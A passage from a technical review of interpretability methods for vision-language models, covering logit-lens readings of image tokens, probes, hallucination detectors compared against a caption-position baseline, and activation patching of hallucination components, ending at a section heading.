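Neo and colleagues tested whether the information about an object is in the tokens over it. They replaced those tokens, before the first layer, with an average token computed from 50,000 other photographs. An average token is a safer replacement than zeros because it resembles the vectors that the model normally receives. They then had the model describe the image, answer a yes-or-no question about the object, or complete an answer beginning "It is a" to a question such as "What is on the bed?" The table gives the share of LLaVA-1.5's correct identifications that became wrong:

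| Tokens replaced (average number) | Description | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the object (13) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Over the object and directly around it (33) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Ranked highest by a gradient method (40) | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random (40) | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusually large vectors (3) | 5% | 0% | 3% |

The tokens next to the object presumably matter because the encoder mixes information between tokens. A researcher who edits only the tokens directly over the knife will leave much of the information about the knife in place. The last row tests the idea that a few background tokens with unusually large vectors store a summary of the whole image. LLaVA evidently doesn't depend on these tokens to identify objects.

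The percentages in the first two columns probably come from about 40 photographs, since every one is a multiple of 1/39 or 1/41, although Neo and colleagues selected 4,318. With so few photographs, the gap between 51% and 36% could be chance. The difference is clear on the open questions, which used about 90 photographs, and in a second model, LLaVA-Phi. Its yes-or-no answers changed in 86% of cases with the object's surroundings included and in 27% with the gradient method.

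The selection also limits how far the result applies to hallucination. Neo and colleagues kept only photographs in which the model stopped identifying the object once noise covered it. That was sensible for finding where visual information is stored, but it excluded photographs in which the model would name the object from context alone, as it does with the fork.

### How image tokens come to resemble words

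Neo and colleagues also applied the logit lens to 170 photographs with larger objects. In the best layer for each photograph, the top word was the object's exact category at 23.7% of the positions covering the object. The best layer was, on average, number 25.7 of 33, counting the input as a layer. The readings were often more specific than the category. For example, one patch of a patterned sweater gave "diam", probably the start of "diamond". The 23.7% therefore misses many good descriptions, though choosing the best layer separately for each photograph raises the figure.

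The figure for the newer Qwen2-VL-2B was only 6.5%. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) likewise report in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* that logit lens maps are often poor on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. But when they used the maps to outline objects that a phrase refers to, the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 63.2% on one dataset, compared with 59.4% for the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, which does not support a general decline in newer models.

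Fine-tuning with an extra loss sharpened the maps. The loss raises the probability of "cat" at the tokens inside the box around a cat and lowers it elsewhere. The two scores rose to 71.2% and 67.8%, compared with 65.1% and 61.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. How readable image tokens are therefore depends partly on training, and a poor map may mean only that training didn't align them with the output matrix.

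### LatentLens

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, argue that the output matrix is the wrong thing to compare image tokens with. Its rows serve to choose the next word, while an activation in the middle of the network is more like the activation of a word that the model has already processed in a sentence. Their method, LatentLens, builds a library of such activations. They ran about 3 million short image descriptions through the language model and stored the vectors of individual words at eight layers, with at most 20 examples of each token per layer. For an image token *h*, LatentLens looks up the stored vectors *r* with the highest cosine similarity:

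similarity = (*h* · *r*) / (‖*h*‖ ‖*r*‖)

The method returns the five closest matches and the phrases they came from. For a patch on a church tower, one match was the word "clocks" in "large tower with clocks".

Krojer and colleagues tested 15 models. They built nine of them by joining three language models to three vision encoders and training only the connector. The other six were existing models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They compared LatentLens with the logit lens and with an embedding comparison, which finds the nearest input word vectors. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether at least one of the five words related to the patch or to the rest of the image. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators in 84% of 1,020 cases.

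Averaged over all models and layers, LatentLens made 68% of image tokens interpretable, against 32% for the embedding comparison and 24% for the logit lens. The logit lens did poorly mainly in early layers, and with the language model OLMo it reached 60 to 80% in late layers. LatentLens made only 33 to 35% of image tokens interpretable in the two largest models outside the Molmo family.

In the early layers, image tokens were closest to stored words from later layers, often layers 8 to 16. An image token entering the network is thus more like a word the model has already interpreted in context than a raw vocabulary entry. This may be why the embedding comparison misses so much.

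The gap between 68% and 24% probably overstates LatentLens's advantage over the logit lens. LatentLens's stored words all come from image descriptions, while the logit lens can return any token in the vocabulary, including punctuation and pieces of words. The judge also received whole words from LatentLens. Limiting the logit lens to the same words would make the comparison fairer.

The judge was also lenient. Krojer and colleagues trained one connector solely to answer whether an object was at the top or the bottom of the image. With LatentLens, the judge still rated about 38% of its tokens interpretable, based on generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". After 100 steps of ordinary caption training, the rate was only 12%. So 68% is well above what an untrained connector would give, but some of the tokens counted as interpretable may have matched only words that fit almost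 any photograph.

### How readings mislead

Some readings are predictions of the next word. When Krojer and colleagues applied the logit lens to an image containing printed text, it gave "potato" at the word "couch", while LatentLens gave "couch". In the kitchen, a token over the knife could yield "fork" because "fork" often follows "knife and" in text, even though the model has represented the knife correctly. A researcher who thought the model had misperceived the knife would look for the fault in the wrong place.

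The tuned lens is a version of the logit lens that is trained to add a small correction at each layer so that the reading matches the model's final output. Krojer and colleagues found that it lowered the rate of interpretable tokens compared with the logit lens in three of four models, from 34% to 25% in the best of them. This is likely because the final output at an image position is a prediction of the next word.

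Another problem is that tokens shared between words add noise, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Internal confidence is the highest probability among the tokens of a name, so if "hot dog" consists of the tokens "hot" and "dog", a photograph of a poodle could give "hot dog" a high score.

The words read from image tokens may also come from the language model's own processing. Neo and colleagues found number words at background tokens in a photograph of several apples, as if the model had stored a count there. Replacing those tokens didn't change the model's description, and the number words still appeared in the readings. Saini and colleagues found that patches in late layers often decode to commas, "a" or "in". After they removed the directions that captions share, the same patches decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

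LatentLens matches image tokens to words in phrases that describe other photographs, so a match with "knife" in "fork and knife" does not mean that the image token represents a fork. In a sample of 50 good matches, Krojer and colleagues judged that the words before the matched word improved the description in 64% of cases and were misleading in 8%.

Finally, a maximum over many values tends to be high by chance. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 576 image tokens and 32 layers, so internal confidence is the largest of 18,432 probabilities. If an absent fork had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the threshold at each of them, and these chances were independent, it would pass somewhere in 84% of photographs. With InstructBLIP's 32 image tokens, the figure would be 10%. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring tokens and layers are strongly related. Still, a threshold chosen for one model or image size may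 not suit another, and Jiang and colleagues used thresholds from 10% to 40% for different models. For any given model, the scores of absent objects in similar photographs show how high the maximum goes by chance.

Veikherman and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using ranks. To look for "yellow" in the tokens over a car, they compute the share of other colour words that rank below "yellow" at each token. They summarise these shares for each layer and train a small classifier on the summaries from all layers. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the classifier separated colours the object had from colours it lacked with an AUC of 0.97, against 0.79 for internal confidence. At telling an object's region from the rest of the image, internal confidence scored only 0.53. This may be partly because the rest of the image usually contains many more tokens, and a maximum over more tokens is more likely to be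 high.

### Linear probes

To detect forks, a linear probe learns a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* from the activations for labelled photographs, while the model stays fixed:

probability of a fork = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here σ is the logistic function. The logit lens works similarly, but it takes *w* from a row of the output matrix instead of training it. A probe can therefore find information that does not correspond to any word, but it needs labelled examples and can learn the wrong thing from them.

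A probe with 4,096 weights can separate almost any 4,000 photographs perfectly, even if their labels are random, so only its accuracy on new photographs is meaningful. If all the photographs with forks show kitchens and the others show beaches, the probe may detect kitchens rather than forks. The training set should therefore include kitchens without forks, and a probe trained on shuffled labels should score at chance on new photographs.

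A probe may also read an association instead of the picture. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026) gave models greyscale photographs and trained probes to read each object's usual colour from their activations. In Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, probes could read both the object and its usual colour after the connector. A greyscale photograph of a banana contains no yellow, so the probe must have relied on the kind of object shown. Similarly, a probe for forks might succeed because a knife and a plate make a fork likely.

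A probe's failure to find information also doesn't prove that the information is absent. In those two models, linear probes did much worse on the vision encoder's output than on the connector's. The connector receives the photograph only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained enough to identify the object, but in a form that a linear probe could not easily extract.

### Readable information and used information

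A model can also answer wrongly when a probe can recover the relevant information from its image tokens. *CueClash* (2026) found that a probe on the image tokens entering the language model could explain 86% of the variation in depth, yet the maps the models drew of the same scenes lost much of that information. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports a similar gap for diagrams, whose properties could be read from LLaVA-1.5's image tokens even where the model's predictions failed.

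Veikherman and colleagues tried to estimate how common such errors are. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs, then checked whether probes could find both the object and the correct answer in the image tokens. The probes found both in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. If these figures are right, most of these errors arise after the image has entered the language model, and a better vision encoder would not fix them.

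Probes make mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object and measured how often the probes then found nothing:

lower bound = 1 − (share of errors with no evidence found) / (the same share after adding noise)

For LLaVA the first share is 15.6%, and the reported bound of 77.5% implies that the second is about 69%. For Qwen the bound is 61.0%. The calculation assumes that when the evidence is missing, the probes detect nothing at least as often as they do in the noisy photographs. This assumption is doubtful, because noise hides what the object is as well as its colour. If the tokens identify a banana but do not record its colour, they may still favour "yellow" by association, and the probes would register this as evidence. The true share could therefore be below the bound.

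A small intervention partly supports their interpretation. Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from text tokens to the object's region, which corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found the evidence and 12% of the others. They predicted a difference in this direction, but about three quarters of the errors with readable evidence remained. The intervention may have been too crude, or the model may have no component that reads the information in the form the probes found. Changing individual activations and observing the answer can help distinguish these explanations.

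## Detecting hallucinated words from internal signals

A model's activations might indicate which words in a caption are likely to be wrong, even when nobody knows why the model hallucinates. An application could then delete those words or ask a person to check them. Many published detectors of this kind score well. However, in a comparison that included internal confidence, Chen and colleagues at Princeton University found that a word's position in the caption predicts hallucination about as well as the best detector they tested.

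### Seven detectors

The seven detectors need no training and work during the single run that generates the caption. Each scores every object word, and a higher score means the word is more likely to be hallucinated.

Two of them use only output probabilities. Negative log-likelihood is high when the model gave the word a low probability, and entropy is high when the model spread its probability over many candidate words.

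Three others use activations. Internal confidence is the logit-lens score from the previous section, here subtracted from 1. Contextual Lens instead subtracts from 1 the highest cosine similarity between the word's activation and any image token. The detector from *GLSim* (2025) combines a global and a local similarity:

score = 1 − [ *w* cos(*t*, *r*) + (1 − *w*) · average of cos(*t*, *vᵢ*) ]

Here *t* is the word's activation and *r* is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which represents the whole scene. The vectors *vᵢ* are the *k* image tokens where the logit lens gives the word its highest probabilities. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, *w* is 0.6 and *k* is 32.

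The last two methods add up attention weights. SVAR, from *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), sums the attention from the word to the image tokens over the middle layers and treats low attention as a sign of hallucination. *PAS* (2025) measures attention to the earlier words of the caption and treats high attention as a sign of hallucination.

Chen and colleagues had six models describe 5,000 COCO photographs and used CHAIR to label the objects. They scored only the first mention of each object and left out "orange", because CHAIR counts the colour as the fruit. Between 15% and 26% of the objects were hallucinated, depending on the model. AUROC is the AUC used in earlier sections, with chance at 50%. AUPRC is roughly the share of flagged words that are hallucinated, averaged as the threshold is lowered until the detector catches every hallucinated word. Its chance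 level is the hallucination rate.

### Position in the caption as a baseline

The position baseline scores each word by the position of its first token in the caption. A second version divides this position by the caption's length. Neither uses the image or the meaning of the words. The table gives AUROC in per cent, except in the last column. The averages also include LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose results resemble those of the 13-billion-parameter version.

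| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL2-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Average | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 72.2 | 81.1 | 66.5 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 41.0 |
| Entropy | 73.6 | 82.5 | 68.5 | 65.8 | 67.3 | 71.9 | 42.2 |
| Internal confidence | 74.8 | 88.1 | 69.1 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 76.2 | 48.1 |
| Contextual Lens | 82.3 | 86.7 | 67.4 | 69.6 | 53.9 | 73.2 | 43.4 |
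| GLSim | 82.8 | 86.3 | 64.7 | 79.2 | 80.2 | 79.5 | 49.3 |
| SVAR | 81.4 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 81.3 | 50.4 |
| PAS | 83.4 | 89.1 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 74.9 | 81.2 | 48.7 |
| Position | 83.2 | 88.5 | 73.9 | 77.0 | 72.2 | 79.7 | 45.5 |
| Position ÷ caption length | 84.6 | 88.7 | 74.2 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 80.5 | 49.0 |

On average, SVAR beats position by 1.6 points but beats position divided by caption length by only 0.8 points. The second comparison puts the detectors at a slight disadvantage, because that length is known only once the caption is finished.

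The averages hide a difference between older and newer models. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position divided by length beats every detector, but SVAR beats it by about 5 points on Qwen3-VL-8B, and GLSim beats it by 7.5 points on Gemma 4. No single detector works well on every model. GLSim is the best on Gemma 4 but the worst on Qwen3-VL-8B, where even entropy beats it.

How well position predicts hallucination also depends on the dataset. On photographs from another dataset, Objects365, position's AUROC for Qwen3-VL-8B dropped to 56.8%, while SVAR still reached 71.5%. SVAR must therefore measure something besides position in that model.

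A word's position in a caption helps predict whether it is hallucinated because models tend to hallucinate late. They may mention large, obvious objects first and small, uncertain ones later, or infer new objects from those already mentioned. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) supports a role for context, since changing the image or the preceding text made hallucinations appear earlier. Similarly, in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), the average length of several answers from text-only language models predicted hallucination at least as well as some sophisticated detectors.

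Attention-based detectors inherently depend partly on a token's position in the caption. Suppose 600 image and prompt tokens precede the caption and a head spreads its attention evenly. At the tenth caption token, 1.5% of the attention goes to earlier caption tokens, and at the hundredth, 14%. PAS rises and SVAR's image attention falls, even though the head's attention does not depend on the content.

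### Removing and replacing earlier sentences

A correlation with position doesn't prove that a detector depends on it, so Chen and colleagues edited the captions. They took objects from the fifth sentence onwards, removed all the sentences before the one containing the object, and computed the scores again. This moves the word forward but also removes what the earlier sentences said. In a second test, they therefore replaced those sentences with filler of similar length, such as a remark that the composition is balanced. The word then stays in about the same place but loses its informative context. In effect, they calculated:

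share due to position = 1 − (score drop after replacement / score drop after removal)

For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the share was about 20% for Contextual Lens, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. Internal confidence didn't change, because it is computed only from the image tokens, which come before the caption. The scores based on output probabilities tended to rise, probably because a word is harder to predict without its context.

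PAS's 98% shows that meaningless filler affected it almost exactly as the real sentences did. This is less surprising because PAS uses LLaVA's first layer, where tokens have barely exchanged information. For Qwen3-VL-8B, Chen and colleagues used layer 14 instead, and the direct dependence on position was generally weaker in the newer models.

These percentages show what changes a score, not what makes it accurate. Adding a large multiple of the position to a perfect detector's score would make position account for most of the drop, but the score would still contain all the information about the image. A more direct test is to replace the photograph with a plain grey one and keep the caption and its labels. A detector that uses the image should then fall to chance. Internal confidence and the two probability scores fell to chance or close to it. SVAR and PAS lost very little accuracy on the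 LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, so they were hardly using the image there. SVAR did lose accuracy on Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 4, as did PAS on InternVL2.

### Language-based and image-sensitive hallucinations

Chen and colleagues also used the grey image to sort the hallucinations. If the model still predicted "fork" at the same point in the caption without the photograph, they classed the hallucination as language-based. They called the rest image-sensitive, a mixed group that includes misperceived objects.

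All five white-box detectors beat the probability scores on LLaVA-1.5-13B's language-based hallucinations, by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC. On its image-sensitive hallucinations, the probability scores matched the best white-box detector and beat some of the others by up to 0.11. For Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2, the probability scores beat all five detectors.

The sorting itself probably explains part of this. If the model still produces a word without the photograph, the text strongly predicts that word, so the model is usually confident about it and a detector based on low confidence will miss it. The result is still useful because it means that output probabilities are a poor way to catch errors caused by the language prior.

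Position-dependent detectors fail when the order of the caption changes. Chen and colleagues asked the models to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, as an application for blind users might. LLaVA-1.5-13B then hallucinated much earlier in its captions, and the accuracy of SVAR and PAS fell close to chance. The comparison covered only objects that appeared in both the original and the new captions, so the drop can't be due to the model mentioning different objects. Internal confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim did better than the attention-based detectors in this test. The effect was smaller in the three newer models.

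### What internal signals add to position

A good way to find out whether a detector knows more than position is to combine the two. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the scores from 5,000 other photographs and added the detectors in groups. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the AUPRC rose as follows:

| Scores included | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
| + SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| + Contextual Lens and GLSim | 0.61 |
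| + internal confidence | 0.66 |
| + negative log-likelihood and entropy | 0.71 |

The last step gives a relative gain of 7.6%, although the two scores it adds are weak on their own. Adding SVAR and PAS to position barely helps here, but it helped substantially on Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2 and Gemma 4. The last two steps contributed little in tests on Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B.

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, explain why attention totals mislead. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, real objects receive more image attention than hallucinated ones on average, but at most caption positions hallucinated objects receive as much or more, a reversal called Simpson's paradox. For example, suppose real objects get 0.30 early in the caption and 0.15 late, while hallucinated ones get 0.32 and 0.17. If 80% of real objects come early and 80% of hallucinated ones come late, the averages are 0.27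 for real objects and 0.20 for hallucinated ones. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) likewise found that real and hallucinated objects attract similar amounts of image attention in the layers where models attend to the image most.

Zohrabi and colleagues therefore trained a small network on the attention of each head separately, together with output scores, position and repetition. It reached an AUROC of 93.5%, compared with 81.7% for position and repetition alone. On a test set balanced so that position gave no clue, it still reached 87.7%. This is strong evidence that LLaVA's internal signals contain information about hallucination that position doesn't provide and that averaging over heads destroys. But changes in order still affect the detector. Its accuracy on unusually early hallucinations and unusually late real objects was 62.3%, compared with 52.7% for a version trained without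 the correction for position.

### Predicting hallucination before the first word

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) tried to predict hallucination before the model generates anything. They gave eight models 10,000 questions from six benchmarks. GPT-4 judged the answers, and its verdicts matched the human consensus in 97% of 200 checked cases. They then trained small neural networks as probes on three kinds of activation: the average output of the vision encoder, the last image token, and the last token of the question.

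Probes on the last question token at the final layer had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.93 for seven of the eight models, and 0.61 for FastVLM-7B. The average over all eight was 0.873, compared with 0.694 for the encoder and 0.685 for the last image token. A system could use such a probe to decline risky questions or pass them to a stronger model. At the threshold with the best F1, the probe for Molmo-7B detected 80% of hallucinations, and 54% of the questions it flagged led to one. The probe for Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected 57%, and 49% of the questions it flagged led to a hallucination, so about half of the refusals would have been unnecessary.

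The position objection doesn't apply directly, because there is no caption yet and the probe always reads the same position. Length also matters less, since two thirds of the questions call for "Yes" or "No". *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, found that answer length predicted hallucination with an AUC of 0.782 overall but only 0.449 for short, targeted questions.

But the probe could use a different shortcut by recognising the type of question. Hallucination rates ranged from about 6% in the easiest subject area to 47% for questions about time and video, so a probe that only recognised the subject would beat chance. A probe on the vision encoder's output scored 0.694, even though the encoder never receives the question. This may be partly because diagrams and optical illusions come from harder benchmarks than ordinary photographs do. In three models, the probe on the last question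 token already reached about 0.86 at the earliest layer tested, where the model has done little to combine the question with the image.

Recognising the subject can't fully explain HALP's performance, because its average AUROC was still about 0.86 within the two largest subject areas. It was 0.69 for questions about knowledge and identity and 0.46, no better than chance, for time and video. Differences between benchmarks could still help HALP within a subject area, and Kogilathota and colleagues did not test a classifier that sees only the question. In *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control for another detector and found that word embeddings of the question and answer gave an accuracy of about 65%, against 79 to 91% for their internal probe. Until someone runs such a control for HALP, its scores show that hallucination is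 predictable on this mix of questions, but not that the model represents its own risk of error.

### Judging a new detector

For captions, the first step is to measure how well a word's position alone predicts hallucination, by computing its AUROC and AUPRC separately for each model on exactly the same words used to test the detector. For short answers, the equivalent baseline is a classifier trained on the question alone. The entropy of the first answer token is another useful baseline, since it comes from the same run as the activations.

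If the detector outperforms word position and probability scores, the next step is to compare each hallucinated word only with real words at nearly the same position. Position alone scores about 50% on such pairs, so a higher score means the detector uses information beyond position. The detector can then be added to a regression that already contains position and the probability scores. Testing this regression on new images shows whether reading activations improves predictions enough to justify the extra work.

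The grey-image test then checks whether the detector uses the photograph. A large drop in performance is necessary but not sufficient evidence of this, because an unusual image can also disturb a detector for unrelated reasons. It is also important to change the order of the caption, as Chen and colleagues did, and to test on a second dataset without retuning the layers.

Finally, a detector used to delete or flag words needs a threshold, chosen on separate images, and a count of its mistakes at that threshold. If 20 of 100 mentioned objects are hallucinated, and the detector flags 70% of those and 20% of the real ones, it flags 14 hallucinated objects and 16 real ones. Deleting every flagged word would then remove more real objects than hallucinated ones.

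## Locating the components that cause a hallucination

A detector can flag a word as doubtful without showing which part of the model produced it. Researchers usually find that part with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to BLIP, an early vision-language model, and later studies have applied it to hallucination.

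### Three runs

Suppose the model correctly answers "Yes" when asked whether a photograph shows a knife on the counter. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the original photograph and saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the researcher spoils the photograph so that the model can no longer detect the knife. The restored run uses the spoiled photograph again, but a hook replaces the output of one component, say the attention sublayer of layer 15, with the output saved from the clean run. Later layers then compute from this mixture of clean and corrupted activations.

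In each run the researcher records the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. If this gap is +3.0 in the clean run, −0.5 in the corrupted run and +1.6 in the restored run, then:

total effect = 3.0 − (−0.5) = 3.5

indirect effect = 1.6 − (−0.5) = 2.1

share recovered = 2.1 / 3.5 = 60%

The researcher repeats the restored run for every component and compares the shares.

The shares for different sublayers can't simply be added together. If two sublayers carry the same information, restoring either one might recover 60% and restoring both only 70%. A share can also be negative, when restoring a component moves the model further from the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend measuring the logit gap rather than the probability of the right answer, because probability can hide components with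 negative shares. In one of their tests on the text-only model GPT-2, the right answer had a probability of only 3% in the corrupted run, so no component could lower it by more than 3 points, and one head known to hurt performance went undetected.

In ablation, the researcher leaves the photograph unchanged and removes or weakens a component's output during a normal run by setting it to zero, replacing it with an average or scaling it down. This tests whether the model needs the output, whereas patching tests whether the component's clean output is enough to restore the answer. A component may be enough to restore the answer even if the model doesn't need it, because another component can carry the same information. Setting an output to zero can also break the model for reasons unrelated to the photograph, since later layers never received zeros there during training.

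### Noise or an edited image

The result depends partly on how the researcher corrupts the input. Gaussian noise requires no preparation, but it gives the model inputs unlike its training data. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with replacing a word or phrase with a similar one, such as "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum". When GPT-2 recalled facts, noise produced a clear peak in the MLP sublayers around layer 16, while swapping produced hardly any peak. In a task about names, restoring one group of heads closed the whole logit gap after a swap but only half of it after noise. The noise had apparently also disturbed the later heads that use this group's output.

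For images, the equivalent of a swap is a second photograph that differs in one respect. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) patched BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B using pairs such as a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass. MLP sublayers in the early and middle layers had large effects with these pairs, whereas only the last layer stood out with noise. They consider the pairs more reliable partly because studies of text-only models had also found the middle layers important, which is a weak reason. Better evidence is that the results for BLIP closely resembled those from natural pairs when they used an image generator to change one thing in the original.

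Some findings hardly depend on how the image is corrupted. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test on Qwen3-VL-4B that restored the text positions at all layers. The model then answered 95 to 97% of questions about relations and locations correctly, whether the corrupted image was noise, plain black or plain white. It answered 82% of recognition questions correctly with noise and 92% with black or white. But the test restores so much of the network at once that rankings of single components could still vary with the type of corruption.

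Edited images have another advantage for studying hallucinations, because the model can be wrong about one image and right about the other. Suppose the model stops reporting a nonexistent fork when the researcher edits the knife out of the photograph. Patching activations between the two versions can show which components cause the model to answer "Yes" about the fork when the knife is present. Noise is less useful here because it hides the knife, the plate and the rest of the kitchen together.

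### Tracing objects that are in the image

In *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat about objects in 500 COCO photographs. They added noise to the whole photograph, which lowered the probability of "yes", and then restored the original attention outputs, MLP outputs or residual stream. They did this separately at each layer and for seven groups of positions, such as the image tokens over the object or the last position of the prompt, and measured how much of the lost probability each restoration recovered.

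The attention sublayers of the middle layers had a strong effect at the last position. Attention from the last position to the object's image tokens rose sharply around layer 15. In the residual stream, the image positions mattered most in layers 0 to 10, and the last position in layers 18 to 31. The middle layers therefore seem to move information about an object from the image tokens to the last position.

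This doesn't show what causes a hallucination, because every object in the questions was present and the right answer was always "Yes". A component that pushes the model towards "yes" for any clear photograph, whatever the question, would also score well. Telling the difference would require questions about absent objects.

Li and colleagues also used their measurements to build an intervention. At the last position, it takes the outputs of the three attention and three MLP sublayers with the largest effects and adds them again in later layers, weighted by the share each had recovered. For LLaVA, the proportion of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 52.8% to 34.6%. Recall rose slightly, from 77.3% to 78.2%, so shorter or emptier captions can't explain the drop.

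The results on POPE are less convincing. Accuracy on the random split rose from 83.3% to 89.8%, but Yin and colleagues had measured 87.1% for the same model with plain greedy decoding, and 89.6% after changing close calls to "Yes". The causal weights also added little, raising accuracy on the adversarial split from 84.4% to 85.2%. The range of layers mattered more. Accuracy was only 78.5% when Li and colleagues used the method only in the first ten layers, and 80.4% when they used it only in the last ten. Tracing led them to a useful part of the network, but they might also have found it by trying a few ranges of layers.

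### Comparing right and hallucinated answers

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits*, Liu and colleagues looked for components whose effects differ between correct and hallucinated answers. They gave each of five models 1,000 questions from POPE's adversarial split, added noise to the image tokens, and restored one attention or MLP sublayer at a time. They divided each indirect effect by the total effect and compared the averages for the two groups of answers.

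A sublayer counted only if its effects on right and hallucinated answers differed by more than 0.3 standard deviations and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many sublayers. The correction keeps the expected share of false discoveries at 5%. Liu and colleagues call the sublayers with larger effects on right answers the grounding pathway, and those with larger effects on hallucinated answers the hallucination pathway.

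| Model | Sublayers in the model | Grounding | Hallucination | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72 | 14 | 12 | 36% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 64 | 18 | 30 | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 80 | 11 | 20 | 39% |
| InternVL3-8B | 56 | 21 | 6 | 48% |
| InternVL3-14B | 96 | 29 | 16 | 47% |

Between 26 and 48 sublayers qualified in each model, which is a lot for a circuit. In LLaVA, they make up three quarters of the network. Their effects also overlap. Restoring a whole pathway at once produced, on average, about a third of the sum of its sublayers' separate effects.

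Grounding components were mostly in the middle and late layers, and hallucination components in the early layers and at both ends of the network. Liu and colleagues consider this pattern common to all four models they compared because the depth distributions did not differ significantly between any two of them. But with so few components per model, the test could easily miss a real difference. The models' layer-by-layer effect profiles hardly matched, with correlations from −0.33 to +0.24, and the two InternVL3 models were no more alike than models from different families. A researcher who finds an important sublayer in one model therefore has to repeat the search in the next.

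### Why the grounding components change sign

When the model answered correctly, restoring a grounding component moved it towards the right answer, by an average of 0.13 to 1.59 logits depending on the model. When the model hallucinated, restoring the same components moved it towards the wrong answer, by 0.07 to 1.08 logits. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the language prior had influenced the grounding components themselves.

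A simpler explanation for the change of sign is that the clean run is itself wrong when the model hallucinates. Suppose the gap for the fork is −2.0 with the original photograph and +0.5 with noise, because the model tends to answer "No" when it can't make anything out. Restoring a component that contributes a lot to the answer moves the gap towards −2.0, perhaps to −0.7, so its indirect effect is −1.2. The effect would be negative whether the component misread the knife, followed the language prior or only passed on an earlier mistake. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that restoration pulls the model towards its original, hallucinated answer, but this pull alone could produce the change of sign.

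The name "hallucination pathway" is also misleading. When the model hallucinated, restoring one of these components moved it slightly towards the right answer on average in four of the five models. When the model was right, restoring one moved it away from the right answer in all five. These components seem to push the model away from whatever answer it gives. Testing whether they cause hallucinations requires ablation.

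### Suppressing the hallucination components

Liu and colleagues next scaled down the outputs of the hallucination components during normal runs. They used 100 questions to choose the scaling factor, which was a half for four models and a quarter for Qwen3-VL. In LLaVA, halving the outputs of all 30 components lowered accuracy by 9 points, so they halved only those of the ten strongest. Hallucination rates fell by 40% in LLaVA, 42% in InternVL3-14B, 52% in Qwen3-VL, 64% in InternVL3-8B and 76% in Llama, and accuracy fell by at most 2 points.

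Scaling down equal numbers of random components in three of the models raised hallucination slightly, by 3.0 points on average, so the choice of components matters. Steering vectors, which change activations along a single direction, worked less well overall than scaling the chosen components. One such method, which uses a direction found by a classifier, lowered hallucination rates by 4.1 points on average, compared with 7.4 for scaling, though it did slightly better on InternVL3-8B (11 points against 10). Removing the difference between average hallucinated and average correct activations didn't reduce hallucination in any of the three models tested. Liu and colleagues suggest that one direction isn't enough, because the strongest one accounts for only 45 to 69% of the variation they measured in hallucinated activations.

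The main problem is what happened to misses. Liu and colleagues don't list them for the final test, but the accuracy figures imply them if half the questions are about absent objects, as in POPE generally:

| Model | Questions | Hallucinations | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 500 | 21 → 10 | 38 → 54 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 400 | 10 → 6 | 36 → 40 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 500 | 46 → 11 | 30 → 66 |
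| InternVL3-8B | 500 | 39 → 14 | 19 → 54 |
| InternVL3-14B | 400 | 31 → 18 | 17 → 31 |

In every model, misses rose by at least as much as hallucinations fell. Llama made 35 fewer hallucinations and 36 more misses. Adding a constant to the logit of "No" could have much the same result, but the study doesn't include that control. The test on random components is no substitute, because it shows only that most components don't push the model towards "No".

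Liu and colleagues argue that the two pathways have distinct functions because setting the grounding components to zero reduced accuracy to about 50% in all five models. But they removed the grounding pathway completely and only weakened the other. When they halved the grounding components instead, accuracy changed by no more than 2 points in any model, and InternVL3-14B's hallucinations fell from 10 to 4 out of 50. The sample is small, but this result doesn't fit a clean division between components that ground answers and components that cause hallucinations.

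### LLaVA's four answers

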